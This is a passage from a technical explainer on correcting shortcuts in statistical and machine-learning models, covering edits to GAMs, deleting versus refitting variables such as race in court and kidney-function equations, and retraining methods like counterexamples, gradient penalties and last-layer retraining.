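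The temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F. Low temperature can be a sign of sepsis, but the physician knew of no reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, and removed the peak by interpolation. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The suspected cause was that doctors first give these children something to bring the fever down and wait to see whether it works, so any sepsis treatment comes too late to be counted in the label. The physician flattened this dip. Isotonic regression removed several smaller dips between 104 and 105.5°F that had no medical explanation. The physician considered this edit safe because a child whose temperature fell in one of those dips might otherwise miss treatment. But isotonic regression also lowers the peaks next to the dips, as the five-bin example shows.

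The predicted risk fluctuated as breathing rate rose above normal. The physician removed the fluctuations with isotonic regression rather than a straight line, because a straight line would also have removed a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. Rates in that range are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis.

The physician's blood pressure edits favored false alarms over missed cases of sepsis. Predicted risk fell at very low pressures, but only 19 of the 5,000 sampled children had readings more than 20 points below normal, and most of those readings were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the scores there anyway. A sudden rise in risk at the high end of the curve probably also came from bad readings, but the physician left it in. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening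 in the opposite direction, because false alarms do more harm there.

This preference is sensible, but it's a judgement about how harmful different errors are, and editing the curve to reflect it makes the output less of an estimate of risk. Lowering the cut-off for treatment would also catch more cases and would leave the predicted risks as estimates, though it would cause more false alarms among all children.

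### Why accuracy is a poor test of an edit

The 0.0004 fall in accuracy after the age edit equals two patients out of 5,000. Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction falls on the right side of a cut-off, so an edit can change it only when predictions for patients in the edited bins cross that cut-off. Even if the edit had turned all 28 affected patients into errors, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.0056. GAM Changer can also calculate accuracy for the selected bins alone, where two new errors among 28 patients lower it by 7 percentage points.

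Neither figure shows whether the edit was right, and figures from held-out patients wouldn't either. The two "false positives" survived with hospital care, so their survival isn't evidence that they would have been safe at home.

A more sensitive measure can make a good edit look harmful. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. Suppose an editor raises the predicted risk for asthmatics from 5 to 25 per cent, their true risk without admission in the invented example. The Brier score rises from 0.048 to 0.088 for asthmatics in the hospital's records, of whom 5 per cent died. It would fall from 0.228 to 0.188 for asthmatics sent home, of whom 25 per cent would die. The hospital can calculate the first change but not the second. Across all patients in its records, one in ten of whom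 is asthmatic, the score rises from about 0.093 to 0.097.

Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as secondary and say that an edited model should be judged by how it performs in its intended use. They planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time. No results from that study seem to have been published, so for now the case for the clinical edits depends on the physicians' reasons for making them.

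### Edits to models of earthquakes and storms

Hsiao and colleagues edited a GAM much more heavily and measured the resulting loss in performance on held-out data. Their model predicts lateral spreading, the sideways movement of wet ground during an earthquake, using data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. It had learned that spreading is less likely where groundwater is very shallow, and also where violent shaking and shallow groundwater occur together. Both rules contradict the physics. The groundwater rule came from only 21 training sites with water less than 0.7 metres down, two of which had spread.

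The team selected the parts of the groundwater and shaking curves that looked physically plausible, fitted a smooth monotonic curve to them, and replaced the original with it. For distance to the river, they drew a step by hand. They then built new pair terms by adding the new curves together and rescaling the sum, and used these to replace the parts of the old grids that differed most from them. On the test sites, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by predicting spreading where none had happened. The method for the pair terms may partly explain the decline, because a replaced cell repeats what the single curves already contribute and the model counts the same effect twice.

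Hsiao and colleagues accept this tradeoff for a model that is consistent with physics. They discuss a site 90 metres from a river where the ground shook hard but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, largely because of a pair score of −3.7 for being near the river and shaking hard. Editing changed that score to +3.2 and made the prediction wrong. The team prefers the edited model's reasoning and suspects that something missing from the data, such as soil type, kept the ground in place.

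That explanation is plausible, but the case for editing is weaker here than it was for the asthma rule. The Christchurch labels record what the model is meant to predict, so the lost accuracy means the edited model predicts less well for Christchurch. The edits could help in another city, where shallow groundwater might not go with firmer soil, but the team didn't test the model on another earthquake. Adding soil type and retraining would address the suspected cause directly. The team also left the elevation terms unedited because nobody could say what elevation stood for, although a pair term for elevation and shaking was the most influential term in the original model.

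The storm model resembles the asthma case more closely. Mitchell and colleagues had no labels for overshooting tops, so they trained on labels for convection, the rising air that produces the tops but covers a much larger area. They then edited the model's brightness and texture curves so that it would detect the tops instead. Against the convection labels, recall (the share of labelled pixels the model found) rose from 0.070 to 0.144, and precision (the share of its detections that matched a label) fell from 0.519 to 0.487. The team doesn't regard either figure as the best guide to the model's performance. If only 30 of 100 pixels labelled as convection were overshooting tops, a perfect detector of tops would be marked as missing the other 70.

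They relied instead on meteorological knowledge and on looking through many images, and found that editing the curves too finely made the model worse. They advise making general changes first, then checking them on separate data. They also say that testing the edited model on a large set of images in which people have marked the storm tops by hand would settle how good it is. Marking the images would take a lot of work but harm nobody, unlike the trial that would be needed for pneumonia.

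Experts can also choose a model's terms and let the training program set the scores, which makes the correction a form of retraining. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, did this with a GAM that imitates a neural network controlling an offshore wind farm. One curve would have made the farm persist in its forecasting errors regardless of what the grid needed, so they replaced it with a term combining two inputs that experts could justify. The expert version matched the network's actions somewhat less closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) falling from 0.61 to 0.57. In simulations, the cost of missing the farm's power schedule rose from €0.36 to €0.63 per megawatt of capacity every 15 minutes, compared with €3.22 with no control.

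### A readable stand-in for a language model

Owners of an unreadable model can sometimes build a readable one from its answers and edit that. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with large language models. For a decision such as approving a loan, the language model lists the relevant yes-or-no factors. It then rates how likely approval is for up to 256 combinations of them, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A fitting program estimates both the probability each phrase stands for and the weights of the readable model, a logistic regression that includes terms for pairs of factors.

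To exclude a factor, the user sets its weight to zero and drops every pair term that contains it, which avoids the leftovers described above. In one example, excluding credit history raises an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6 to 52.3 per cent. In a comparison by He and colleagues, telling the language model in words to ignore a factor removed between 6 and 43 per cent of the factor's influence, depending on the model and the method, while the edit removed all of it. In a separate user study, experts' edits corrected 38 per cent of IDEA's errors, compared with 12 per cent when they gave equivalent feedback in words to a language model that reasons step by step.

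The exclusion is perfect by arithmetic, but only within the equation. The language model still reads the applicant's file to fill in the other factors, and it guesses any that the file doesn't settle. If it guesses from a poor credit history that the applicant has an unstable job, credit history still affects the decision. The test held the other factors constant, so it could not have detected this effect.

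### Rules laid over a model until it is retrained

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and stores corrections in a layer around it. In the paper's example, a bank approves loans for people over 30 with a master's degree and an income above 50,000, then lowers the age limit to 26. A model trained on past decisions will keep rejecting 28-year-olds until the bank has relabelled its old data or collected enough new cases.

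The layer shows the user a readable rule that approximates the model's behaviour, and the user changes the rule's age threshold from 30 to 26. When a 28-year-old applies, the layer changes the age to 31 and runs the model again. The applicant gets the loan if the model now approves it. If the model still rejects the application, the reason is something other than age, and the rejection holds. The paper calls this a soft constraint. With a hard constraint, the layer imposes the user's answer whatever the model predicts, which makes it an ordinary output override. A bank might need that to meet a legal requirement.

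An editor could apply a soft constraint to the pneumonia model by entering "no asthma" for every asthmatic patient and using the resulting risk. This would bypass the asthma term and all its pair terms. But, like deleting the rule, it would leave these patients' predicted risk too low.

Daly and colleagues tested the layer on four public datasets with a simulated user. Soft constraints generally improved accuracy between retrainings. When the underlying model had seen only 2 per cent of the data, soft constraints soon fell behind a model repeatedly retrained on newly labelled cases, while hard constraints did better than that model. These results probably overstate the layer's benefit, because the simulated user took its corrections from rules learned on the complete dataset, including the test cases, and no real user would have that information.

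The layer is meant as a temporary patch. Once the training data reflect a new policy, the owners can turn the user's rule into a constraint on training. The layer keeps applying a stored rule until someone removes it, even if the model has been retrained and no longer makes the mistake.

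## Deleting a variable compared with refitting without it

A team that objects to a variable can delete its term from the trained equation, or remove the variable from the data and retrain. The two methods usually produce different equations, because retraining adjusts the coefficients of the remaining variables to make up for part of what the removed variable contributed to the predictions.

### How one variable becomes a proxy for another

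Suppose an outcome y depends on two variables:

y = a + bx + cz

Suppose also that z tends to move with x, so that on average

z = k + dx

Deleting z after training leaves y = a + bx, and the weight on x is still b. A refit without z looks for the line that best predicts y from x alone. Putting the second equation into the first gives that line:

y = (a + ck) + (b + cd)x

The weight on x has gained cd, the part of z's effect that x can predict, and x has become a proxy for z. The gain is zero only if z doesn't help predict y (c = 0) or x carries no information about z (d = 0). Economists call this gain omitted-variable bias. The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression.

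*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) works through an invented example in which a court predicts which of 100 defendants will fail to appear. Half are Black and half white, and 40 of the Black defendants and 15 of the white ones have a criminal record. An equation fitted with both variables starts at 3.8 per cent, adds 54.1 percentage points for a record and adds 33.0 for being Black. Of the 55 defendants with a record, 73 per cent are Black, compared with 22 per cent of the 45 without one, so d, the difference between these shares, is about 0.505. The product cd is 33.0 × 0.505, or nearly 17 points. Refitting without race raises the weight on a record by about that much, from 54.1 to 70.7. The higher weight also applies to white defendants with a record, because a record now serves partly as a proxy for being Black.

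This is arithmetic that holds whether or not any of the weights measures a cause, so it can't show which variable is the real one and which is the proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) considers two variables that predict an outcome equally well because one determines the other. An auditor could conclude that either is a proxy for the other, depending on which one the audit starts from, so somebody has to decide beforehand which variable is objectionable.

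### When a proxy is welcome

If z was a legitimate signal, the team usually wants a proxy for it. Suppose a hospital wants to use a pneumonia model but doesn't measure blood oxygen on arrival. Deleting the oxygen term would lose everything it contributed, but a refit would probably recover some of that information by putting more weight on breathing rate, which tends to rise as oxygen falls.

If z was forbidden, the same process defeats the purpose of removing it. The court in the example removed race so that it would not affect anyone's score, but the refit restored half of race's effect through criminal records.

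Refitting can also extend a shortcut to patients it didn't affect before. Suppose the pneumonia model gives wheezing a weight of +0.30 and asthma the invented weight of −0.85 used earlier, and that wheezing patients are 40 percentage points more likely than others to have asthma. Refitting without asthma would change the weight on wheezing to roughly 0.30 − 0.85 × 0.4 = −0.04. Wheezing would go from raising the predicted risk to slightly lowering it, even for patients who wheeze for another reason and never received the fast treatment that asthmatics got. Deleting the asthma term would leave the wheezing weight at +0.30.

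### Training with the variable, then averaging it out

A team could try to remove every proxy along with the forbidden variable, but that may leave little to predict with. Yang and Dobbie studied 264,379 criminal cases from New York City and found that all the commonly used inputs were correlated with race.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, instead proposed training the model with the forbidden variable, so that other variables don't act as proxies for it, and then setting that variable to its average for everyone when making predictions. They illustrated the method with data from a system that American states use to select unemployed people for help in finding work. They report that it removes proxy effects while keeping more predictive accuracy than banning the contentious variables would.

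In the court example, half the defendants are Black, so everyone's score includes half of the 33.0 points:

| Equation | Risk without a record | Risk with a record | Average risk | Gap between Black and white averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with race | 4% if white, 37% if Black | 58% if white, 91% if Black | 50% | 60 points |
| Race term deleted | 4% | 58% | 34% | 27 points |
| Refit without race | 11% | 82% | 50% | 35 points |
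| Race averaged out | 20% | 74% | 50% | 27 points |

Deleting race and averaging it out give a defendant's record the same weight, so they leave the same gap. But deletion scores everyone as if they belonged to the group coded as zero, here white defendants, so it predicts that 34 per cent of defendants will fail to appear when half will. In a GAM with centred curves, deleting a term already averages the variable out, at least in log-odds. Pope and Sydnor's remedy is therefore a post-hoc edit to a model trained with the forbidden variable, much like the one Caruana recommends for race and sex.

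The comparison also holds for models with curves and interactions. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, show that the best prediction without the protected variable z is

prediction(x) = Σ prediction(x, z) × P(z | x)

where the sum runs over the groups that z distinguishes. A model trained without z behaves as if it guessed a person's group from x and weighted the groups' predictions by that guess. Averaging out replaces P(z | x) with fixed shares P(z), which are the same for everyone, so x no longer works as a clue to the group.

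### Objections to averaging out

The method requires the forbidden variable for every training case. In an *Iowa Law Review* article, Prince and Schwarcz include models of this kind among their proposed remedies for proxy discrimination, but they write that the process "explicitly discriminates" by group to prevent the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reject that description because the finished equation never uses an individual's own race, though a court might not agree with them.

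Averaging out race also leaves gaps between groups. The remaining 27 points in the court example arise because 80 per cent of the Black defendants have a record, compared with 30 per cent of the white defendants. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records themselves are distorted, and averaging doesn't correct them. The label can have the same fault if it counts arrests instead of crimes. Yang and Dobbie concede both points and know of no systematic correction for distorted records.

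They also offer a variant that fits the equation to white defendants only, arguing that white defendants' records may reflect their conduct more faithfully. In the example, this raises the weight on a record to 66.6 points and gives average predicted risks of 20 per cent for white defendants and 53 per cent for Black defendants. The 33-point gap is nearly as wide as the one after the plain refit. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline group, which can't be determined from the data.

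Averaged-out predictions are also less well calibrated. In the example, the refit correctly predicts that 82 per cent of defendants with a record fail to appear, but the averaged-out equation predicts 74 per cent. For those without a record, it predicts 20 per cent when the true figure is 11. Lindholm and colleagues note that insurance prices free of proxy effects typically have this problem.

A team that wants equal results for different groups may need a different method. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which claims depend only on permitted variables, so there is no proxy effect to remove. The price based on those variables still fails three standard tests of fairness between groups. It fails the test that requires prices to be independent of group membership, for example, because the permitted variable that determines the price has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected one.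 Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove that insurers can make their price classes more alike in group membership only up to a point without making premiums depart from individual risk.

Someone also has to choose the group shares used as weights in the average. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) treats the groups' shares among the insured as the natural choice but allows others, such as shares that make total premiums match expected claims. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) also allows shares chosen for social reasons.

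In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) make this choice by calculating the probability distribution closest to the real one under which a small change in the protected variable leaves the price unchanged. They also require expected losses to stay the same for people with the same permitted characteristics, so that one set of customers doesn't subsidise another. When a law protects several variables, such a distribution may not exist, in which case they combine the solutions for the individual variables into a compromise.

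### A factor that researchers added on purpose

In kidney medicine, researchers have both deleted a variable from an equation and refitted the same equation without it, and have measured the results. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly means infusing a chemical into the blood and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories usually estimate it instead from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

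Earlier studies had found that Black participants had higher average creatinine than others with the same measured GFR, so researchers added a factor to raise Black patients' estimates. The factor raised estimates by 21.2 per cent in MDRD, the older of the two equations in common use, and by 15.9 per cent in its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, according to the *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. The data used to develop MDRD came from 1,628 patients, of whom 187 were Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that study staff assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

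Most learned shortcuts enter a model unintentionally, but here researchers chose to include race, published its coefficient and explained its purpose. They also used the right label, because they fitted the equation to measured GFR, which is what doctors want to know. Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single factor ignores the diversity among Black patients. Whether the factor suits people outside the United States is also unclear. The main complaint is that medicine should not use race in the equation, though the doubt about people outside the United States also concerns accuracy.

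### One patient, three equations

Some American hospitals deleted the factor and gave Black patients the estimate for everyone else. The equation's developers later refitted it without race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared both corrections with the original. The refit changed every coefficient:

| Part of the equation | 2009 original | Factor deleted | 2021 refit |
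|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 141 | 141 | 142 |
| Exponent for higher creatinine | −1.209 | −1.209 | −1.200 |
| Exponent for lower creatinine, men | −0.411 | −0.411 | −0.302 |
| Exponent for lower creatinine, women | −0.329 | −0.329 | −0.241 |
| Factor for each year of age | 0.9929 | 0.9929 | 0.9938 |
| Factor for women | 1.018 | 1.018 | 1.012 |
| Factor for Black patients | 1.159 | none | none |

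"Higher" means above 0.9 mg/dl for men and 0.7 for women, and the equation divides creatinine by that value before applying the exponent. For a Black man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.5, the original equation gives

141 × (1.5 / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^60 × 1.159 ≈ 57

Without the last factor the result is about 50. The refit gives

142 × (1.5 / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^60 ≈ 53

For a white man of the same age with the same creatinine, the original and edited equations both give an estimate of 50, and the refit gives 53. The refit therefore raises an estimate that nobody had objected to.

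The coefficients changed in the directions that cd predicts (the equation multiplies its parts, so the formula applies to their logarithms). In the development data, Black participants were 53 on average, against 44 for the others. They also had higher creatinine, and a smaller share of them were women. The refit made estimates fall less steeply with age and creatinine, and made the factor for women smaller. For a non-Black man with a creatinine of 0.9, it raises the 2009 estimate by about 3 per cent at age 20 and 8 per cent at age 80. Age in the 2021 equation is therefore probably, in small part, a proxy for race. That link between age and race came from who took part in the studies, and in the validation data the Black participants were younger than the others.

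### Who bears the error

Inker and colleagues tested the equations on 4,050 people from 12 other studies, all with measured GFR. The table gives the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 original | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
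| 2021 refit | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Both corrections more than doubled the gap between the groups and reversed its direction. The refit raised the edited equation's estimates by about 3.5 in each group, so it left the gap about the same. This roughly halved the error for Black participants but increased it by a similar amount for everyone else. Only 579 of the participants were Black, so the figures for them are less certain. For example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the original equation's error of 3.7 runs from 1.8 to 5.4.

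The racial make-up of the development data determines how a refit divides the error between the groups. Inker and colleagues reweighted those data so that the share of Black participants ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, which changed each group's error but not the gap between the groups. A refit on such data works much like Pope and Sydnor's averaging, with each group weighted by its share of the people the studies recruited. The actual development data were 31.5 per cent Black. Averaging the race factor over them would multiply everyone's edited estimate by 1.159^0.315, or about 1.05, and give the 60-year-old an estimate of 52. Using the 14.3 per cent share in the validation data would give him 51.

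How deleting the race factor divides the error between groups depends on which group the equation uses as its baseline, an even more arbitrary choice. The developers could have written the equation with a constant of 163 and a factor of 0.863 for patients who are not Black. Every estimate would have been the same, but deleting the factor would then have given everyone the higher estimate, and the error would have fallen on non-Black patients.

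The refit leaves a smaller gap between the groups in how often large errors occur than the edit does. Inker and colleagues also counted how many estimates came within 30 per cent of the measured value. For Black participants, the share was 85.1 per cent with the original equation, 86.4 with the edit and 87.2 with the refit. For other participants, it was 89.5 per cent with both the original and the edit, but 86.5 with the refit. The refit nearly equalises the groups, partly by making the estimates worse for the larger one.

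### Why the task force chose the refit

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the use of race in these equations. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, lists the six criteria it applied over ten months:

- whether laboratories had a standardised test available
- how easily they could adopt the equation
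- how diverse the development data were
- how well estimates matched measured GFR
- what the change would do to care, population tracking and research
- how well the approach served patients

The task force recommended that every American laboratory adopt the refit immediately. It relied mainly on the study by Inker and colleagues, and four of that study's authors were also on the task force.

The refit meets these criteria reasonably well. It needs only the creatinine test that laboratories already run, and nearly a third of the people in its development data were Black. Inker and colleagues argue that the refit may be more equitable than the edit because it averages the difference between groups over everyone. The edit could produce large errors for some Black patients, who already have disproportionately high rates of kidney failure.

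Preferring the refit is a judgement about fairness, since the edit would do better on total error. The average of the two groups' median errors, weighted by their numbers in the validation data, is roughly 1.4 for the edit and 3.9 for the refit, because most of the participants were not Black. A doctor can still reasonably prefer the refit on the grounds that one group shouldn't bear nearly all the error from a decision made for everyone.

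Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, rejects both corrections. He argues that the original equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR, so removing race introduced a difference in treatment. The validation partly supports him. The original equation had a gap of 3.2, less than half the gap after either correction.

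### What the change does to diagnoses

Small changes in the estimate matter near the thresholds doctors use. An estimate below 60 is one of the usual grounds for diagnosing chronic kidney disease. A 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 gets 62 from the original equation, 54 from the edit and 58 from the refit, so either correction puts him below the threshold. The refit raises the estimate for a 60-year-old white man with a creatinine of 1.3 from 59 to 63, moving him above the threshold.

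Inker and colleagues applied the equations to data from a national health survey and projected the results to all American adults. The original equation classified 4.56 million Black adults as diseased, compared with 5.65 million for the edit and 5.18 million for the refit. For other adults, the number stayed at 25.17 million with the edit but fell to 22.02 million with the refit. Williams cites a larger projected drop, in which 5.51 million non-Black adults lose the diagnosis.

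A change in either direction can help or harm patients. A lower estimate can bring earlier diagnosis and treatment, but it can also lead doctors to withhold drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. A higher estimate can delay a diagnosis or expose someone to such a drug. Because the projections count diagnoses, researchers would have to follow the patients whose treatment the switch changed to learn whether it has made people healthier.

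The choice of equation also affects statistics on the disease. The Global Burden of Disease study for 2021 kept the 2009 equation as its reference and converted data from other equations to match it, according to *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* (2025). That paper compares the 2009 equation with the 2021 refit and a newer European equation. A health agency that switches equations will therefore see the number of cases change even if people's kidney function stays the same.

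### A better measurement

Using a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the problem, while both corrections only redistribute it. A 2012 equation that uses cystatin C instead of creatinine never included race. In the validation it was nearly unbiased for both groups, with median errors of 0.1 and 0.7 and a gap of 0.8. But it was no more precise than the creatinine equations, and 84.6 per cent of its estimates for Black participants were within 30 per cent of the measured value.

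Combining the two markers worked better. The combined equation refitted without race gave estimates that were 0.1 too low for Black participants and 2.9 too high for others, a gap of 3.0. More than 90 per cent of its estimates in each group were within 30 per cent of the measured value. Deleting race from the older combined equation without refitting it left a gap of 4.0.

The extra marker helps because it makes c smaller in the formula at the start. The race factor was 1.080 in the combined equation, compared with 1.159 in the equation with creatinine alone. With a smaller c, deleting race loses less information, and refitting passes less of it on to age and the other variables. Inker and colleagues recommend wider use of the combined equation, which will require laboratories to measure cystatin C quickly and cheaply.

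## What retraining fixes and what it disturbs

The kidney equation has so few coefficients that anyone can list what the refit changed. A neural network usually spreads a shortcut over many of its thousands or millions of parameters, so its owners tend to correct the shortcut by retraining. They can change the training cases, the labels, the quantity that training minimises, or how much of the network they retrain. Each method requires them to know something about the shortcut beforehand.

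### Counterexamples and new labels

A counterexample is a training case in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A network that relies on the shortcut gets such cases wrong, and training on them reduces the error by changing the parameters so that the network relies less on the shortcut. To retrain this way, the team must know what the shortcut is and be able to find or make counterexamples.

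Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, measured the effect of a few counterexamples. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, then continued training with a faint marker, four pixels square, in the corner of every automobile picture. To measure the network's reliance on the marker, they added it to 9,000 test pictures of other things. This changed 33.5% of the predictions, compared with 1.2% for the network before it saw any markers.

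The main correction used 50 pictures. Only about half were counterexamples, which were correctly labeled pictures of other classes that had the marker. The rest were automobiles without the marker. The team trained the model for five more rounds on these pictures, along with 5,000 replayed training pictures per round. The control used the same 50 pictures with no markers.

| Pictures in the correction set | Sensitivity after counterexamples | Sensitivity after the same pictures without markers |
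|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

With 50 pictures, accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3 to 80.5 per cent. More than a third of the drop in sensitivity also occurred in the control, so that part probably came from further training without the marker. Even with 200 pictures, the network remained almost five times as sensitive as the clean one. The same updates never lowered the clean network's overall accuracy by more than one percentage point.

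In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues simulated a program that searches many possible experiments for the best one but settles on the wrong region. Ten extra observations at random locations corrected its ranking in none of 19 runs, while five from the neglected region corrected it in all 19. The program's predictions elsewhere did not improve as much. In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly what was wrong because they had built in the error.

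The pneumonia team also knew what was wrong, but its hospital records had no counterexamples, which would have been asthmatics who stayed at home and died.

Relabelling changes the labels on existing training cases. It works well when someone can supply the right label, as the bank with the new age limit could for its old applications. The pneumonia team would have to rely on its own estimate. To raise the average predicted risk of death for asthmatics from the illustrative 5 per cent to 25, it would relabel 20 survivors in every 100 asthmatics as deaths. It would also have to choose which 20, and the model would learn to predict death from whatever those patients had in common.

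### Constraints and penalties

A team that knows only the direction of an effect can forbid the opposite direction. In logistic regression, the training program resets the weight to zero whenever a step gives it the wrong sign, which is why a constrained asthma weight ends up at zero. A neural network has no single asthma weight, and asthma can raise the output for one patient and lower it for another, so the program has to check the slope of the output at many points.

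Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used such slopes to discourage a network from using marked features. Training minimises

prediction error + λ₁ Σ (A × slope)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The slope is the rate at which the sum of the classes' log-probabilities changes with one feature of one training case. A is 1 if an expert has marked that feature as irrelevant in that case and 0 otherwise. The last term is a common penalty on large parameters θ. A larger λ₁ penalizes the network more for responding to marked features. The expert has to know where the shortcut is in each marked case, but doesn't need new data.

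Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade matched the digit during training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent on the test. With the squares marked, the network scored about 96 per cent on the test, as well as one trained on digits without squares. Held-out cases with the same shortcut are a poor guide to how large λ₁ should be, so the team recommends raising it until the error and the penalty are roughly equal.

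A heavy penalty on the asthma column of a logistic regression would do much the same as refitting without asthma, unless someone also marked wheezing for the penalty. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports a related limit on penalties of this general kind, which fail when the shortcut is correlated with features of the case that nobody has identified.

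Another weakness is that a slope measures only the effect of very small changes. A network's output can be flat around every training picture and still change when somebody removes the grey square altogether. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) therefore penalises the slopes throughout a region around each training case. This raised accuracy by 6 per cent on average over the best earlier methods, and it worked with marks on only 20 per cent of the training cases.

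More recent tests are less encouraging about penalties. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square, a background matched to the class, and a colour cast over the whole image. Methods that act on the network's explanations made those explanations look much better, moving up to 14 percentage points more of the importance onto the clothing. But when the shortcut no longer matched the class, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on average.

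Training on versions of the pictures that showed only the clothing did better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. It needs the same clothing outlines as the penalties. It helped less with the colour cast, which covers the clothing as well as the background. All these gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each correction by its score on the test they report.

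### Retraining only the last layer

Most image classifiers consist of many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, followed by a last layer that weights those numbers to choose a class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the layers before the last often learn the right features even when the classifier relies on a shortcut. They used a standard test called Waterbirds, in which 95 per cent of the training pictures show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. An ordinary network was only 74 per cent accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It was 94 per cent accurate on the worse of the two bird types when the birds were shown against plain grey.

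The correction keeps the early layers and replaces the last one with a new layer trained on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Training the new layer is ordinary logistic regression and takes minutes, but somebody has to know the shortcut and label it in that small set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. On a test of hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the shortcut was sex, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent and average accuracy fell from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent. Some of the fall in average accuracy should be expected from a successful correction, because relying on the shortcut raises the average.

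The results on medical images are more mixed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used pictures of skin lesions in which nearly half the benign cases, and none of the cancers, had a coloured patch on the skin. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64 to 86 per cent, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94 to 78 per cent. In the test set, the retrained model found about 100 more of these cancers and wrongly flagged about 275 more of these benign lesions.

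Much of this change probably comes from the share of cancers rather than from patches. Cancers made up only 12 per cent of the training pictures but half of the balanced set, which would tend to make the new last layer predict cancer more often. A team that wanted to remove only the patch rule would have to correct for this shift separately.

Le and colleagues also found units in the early layers that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The new last layer kept some of these units and could not separate the two responses.

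### Correcting one shortcut and exposing another

All these methods target known shortcuts, but data often contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a test with two shortcuts, in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. In training, 95 per cent of the cars appear against a matching background, and 95 per cent appear beside a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

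One correction is to train on a subset in which all groups are the same size. The team can balance the groups by background, by object or by both, depending on which labels it has. The table gives accuracy on the usual mix of pictures, and how many percentage points accuracy drops when one or both cues mislead:

| Training data | Usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
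| Everything | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | none | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | 60.2 | none | 62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing by object removes the object problem but makes the background problem almost four times as bad. Balancing by both removes most of both problems, but the rarest combination makes up only 0.25 per cent of the training pictures, so four equal groups keep only 1 per cent of the data. This probably explains the low accuracy. Retraining only the last layer had a much smaller side effect. With background labels, it reduced the background gap from 14.6 to 9.8 points and widened the object gap from 11.3 to 13.6.

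The effect also occurs with shortcuts that nobody planted. Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, treat a watermark as a sign of a cardboard carton, because many carton pictures in the collection carry one. Adding a watermark raised one network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training meant to make the network rely less on texture, adding a watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points.

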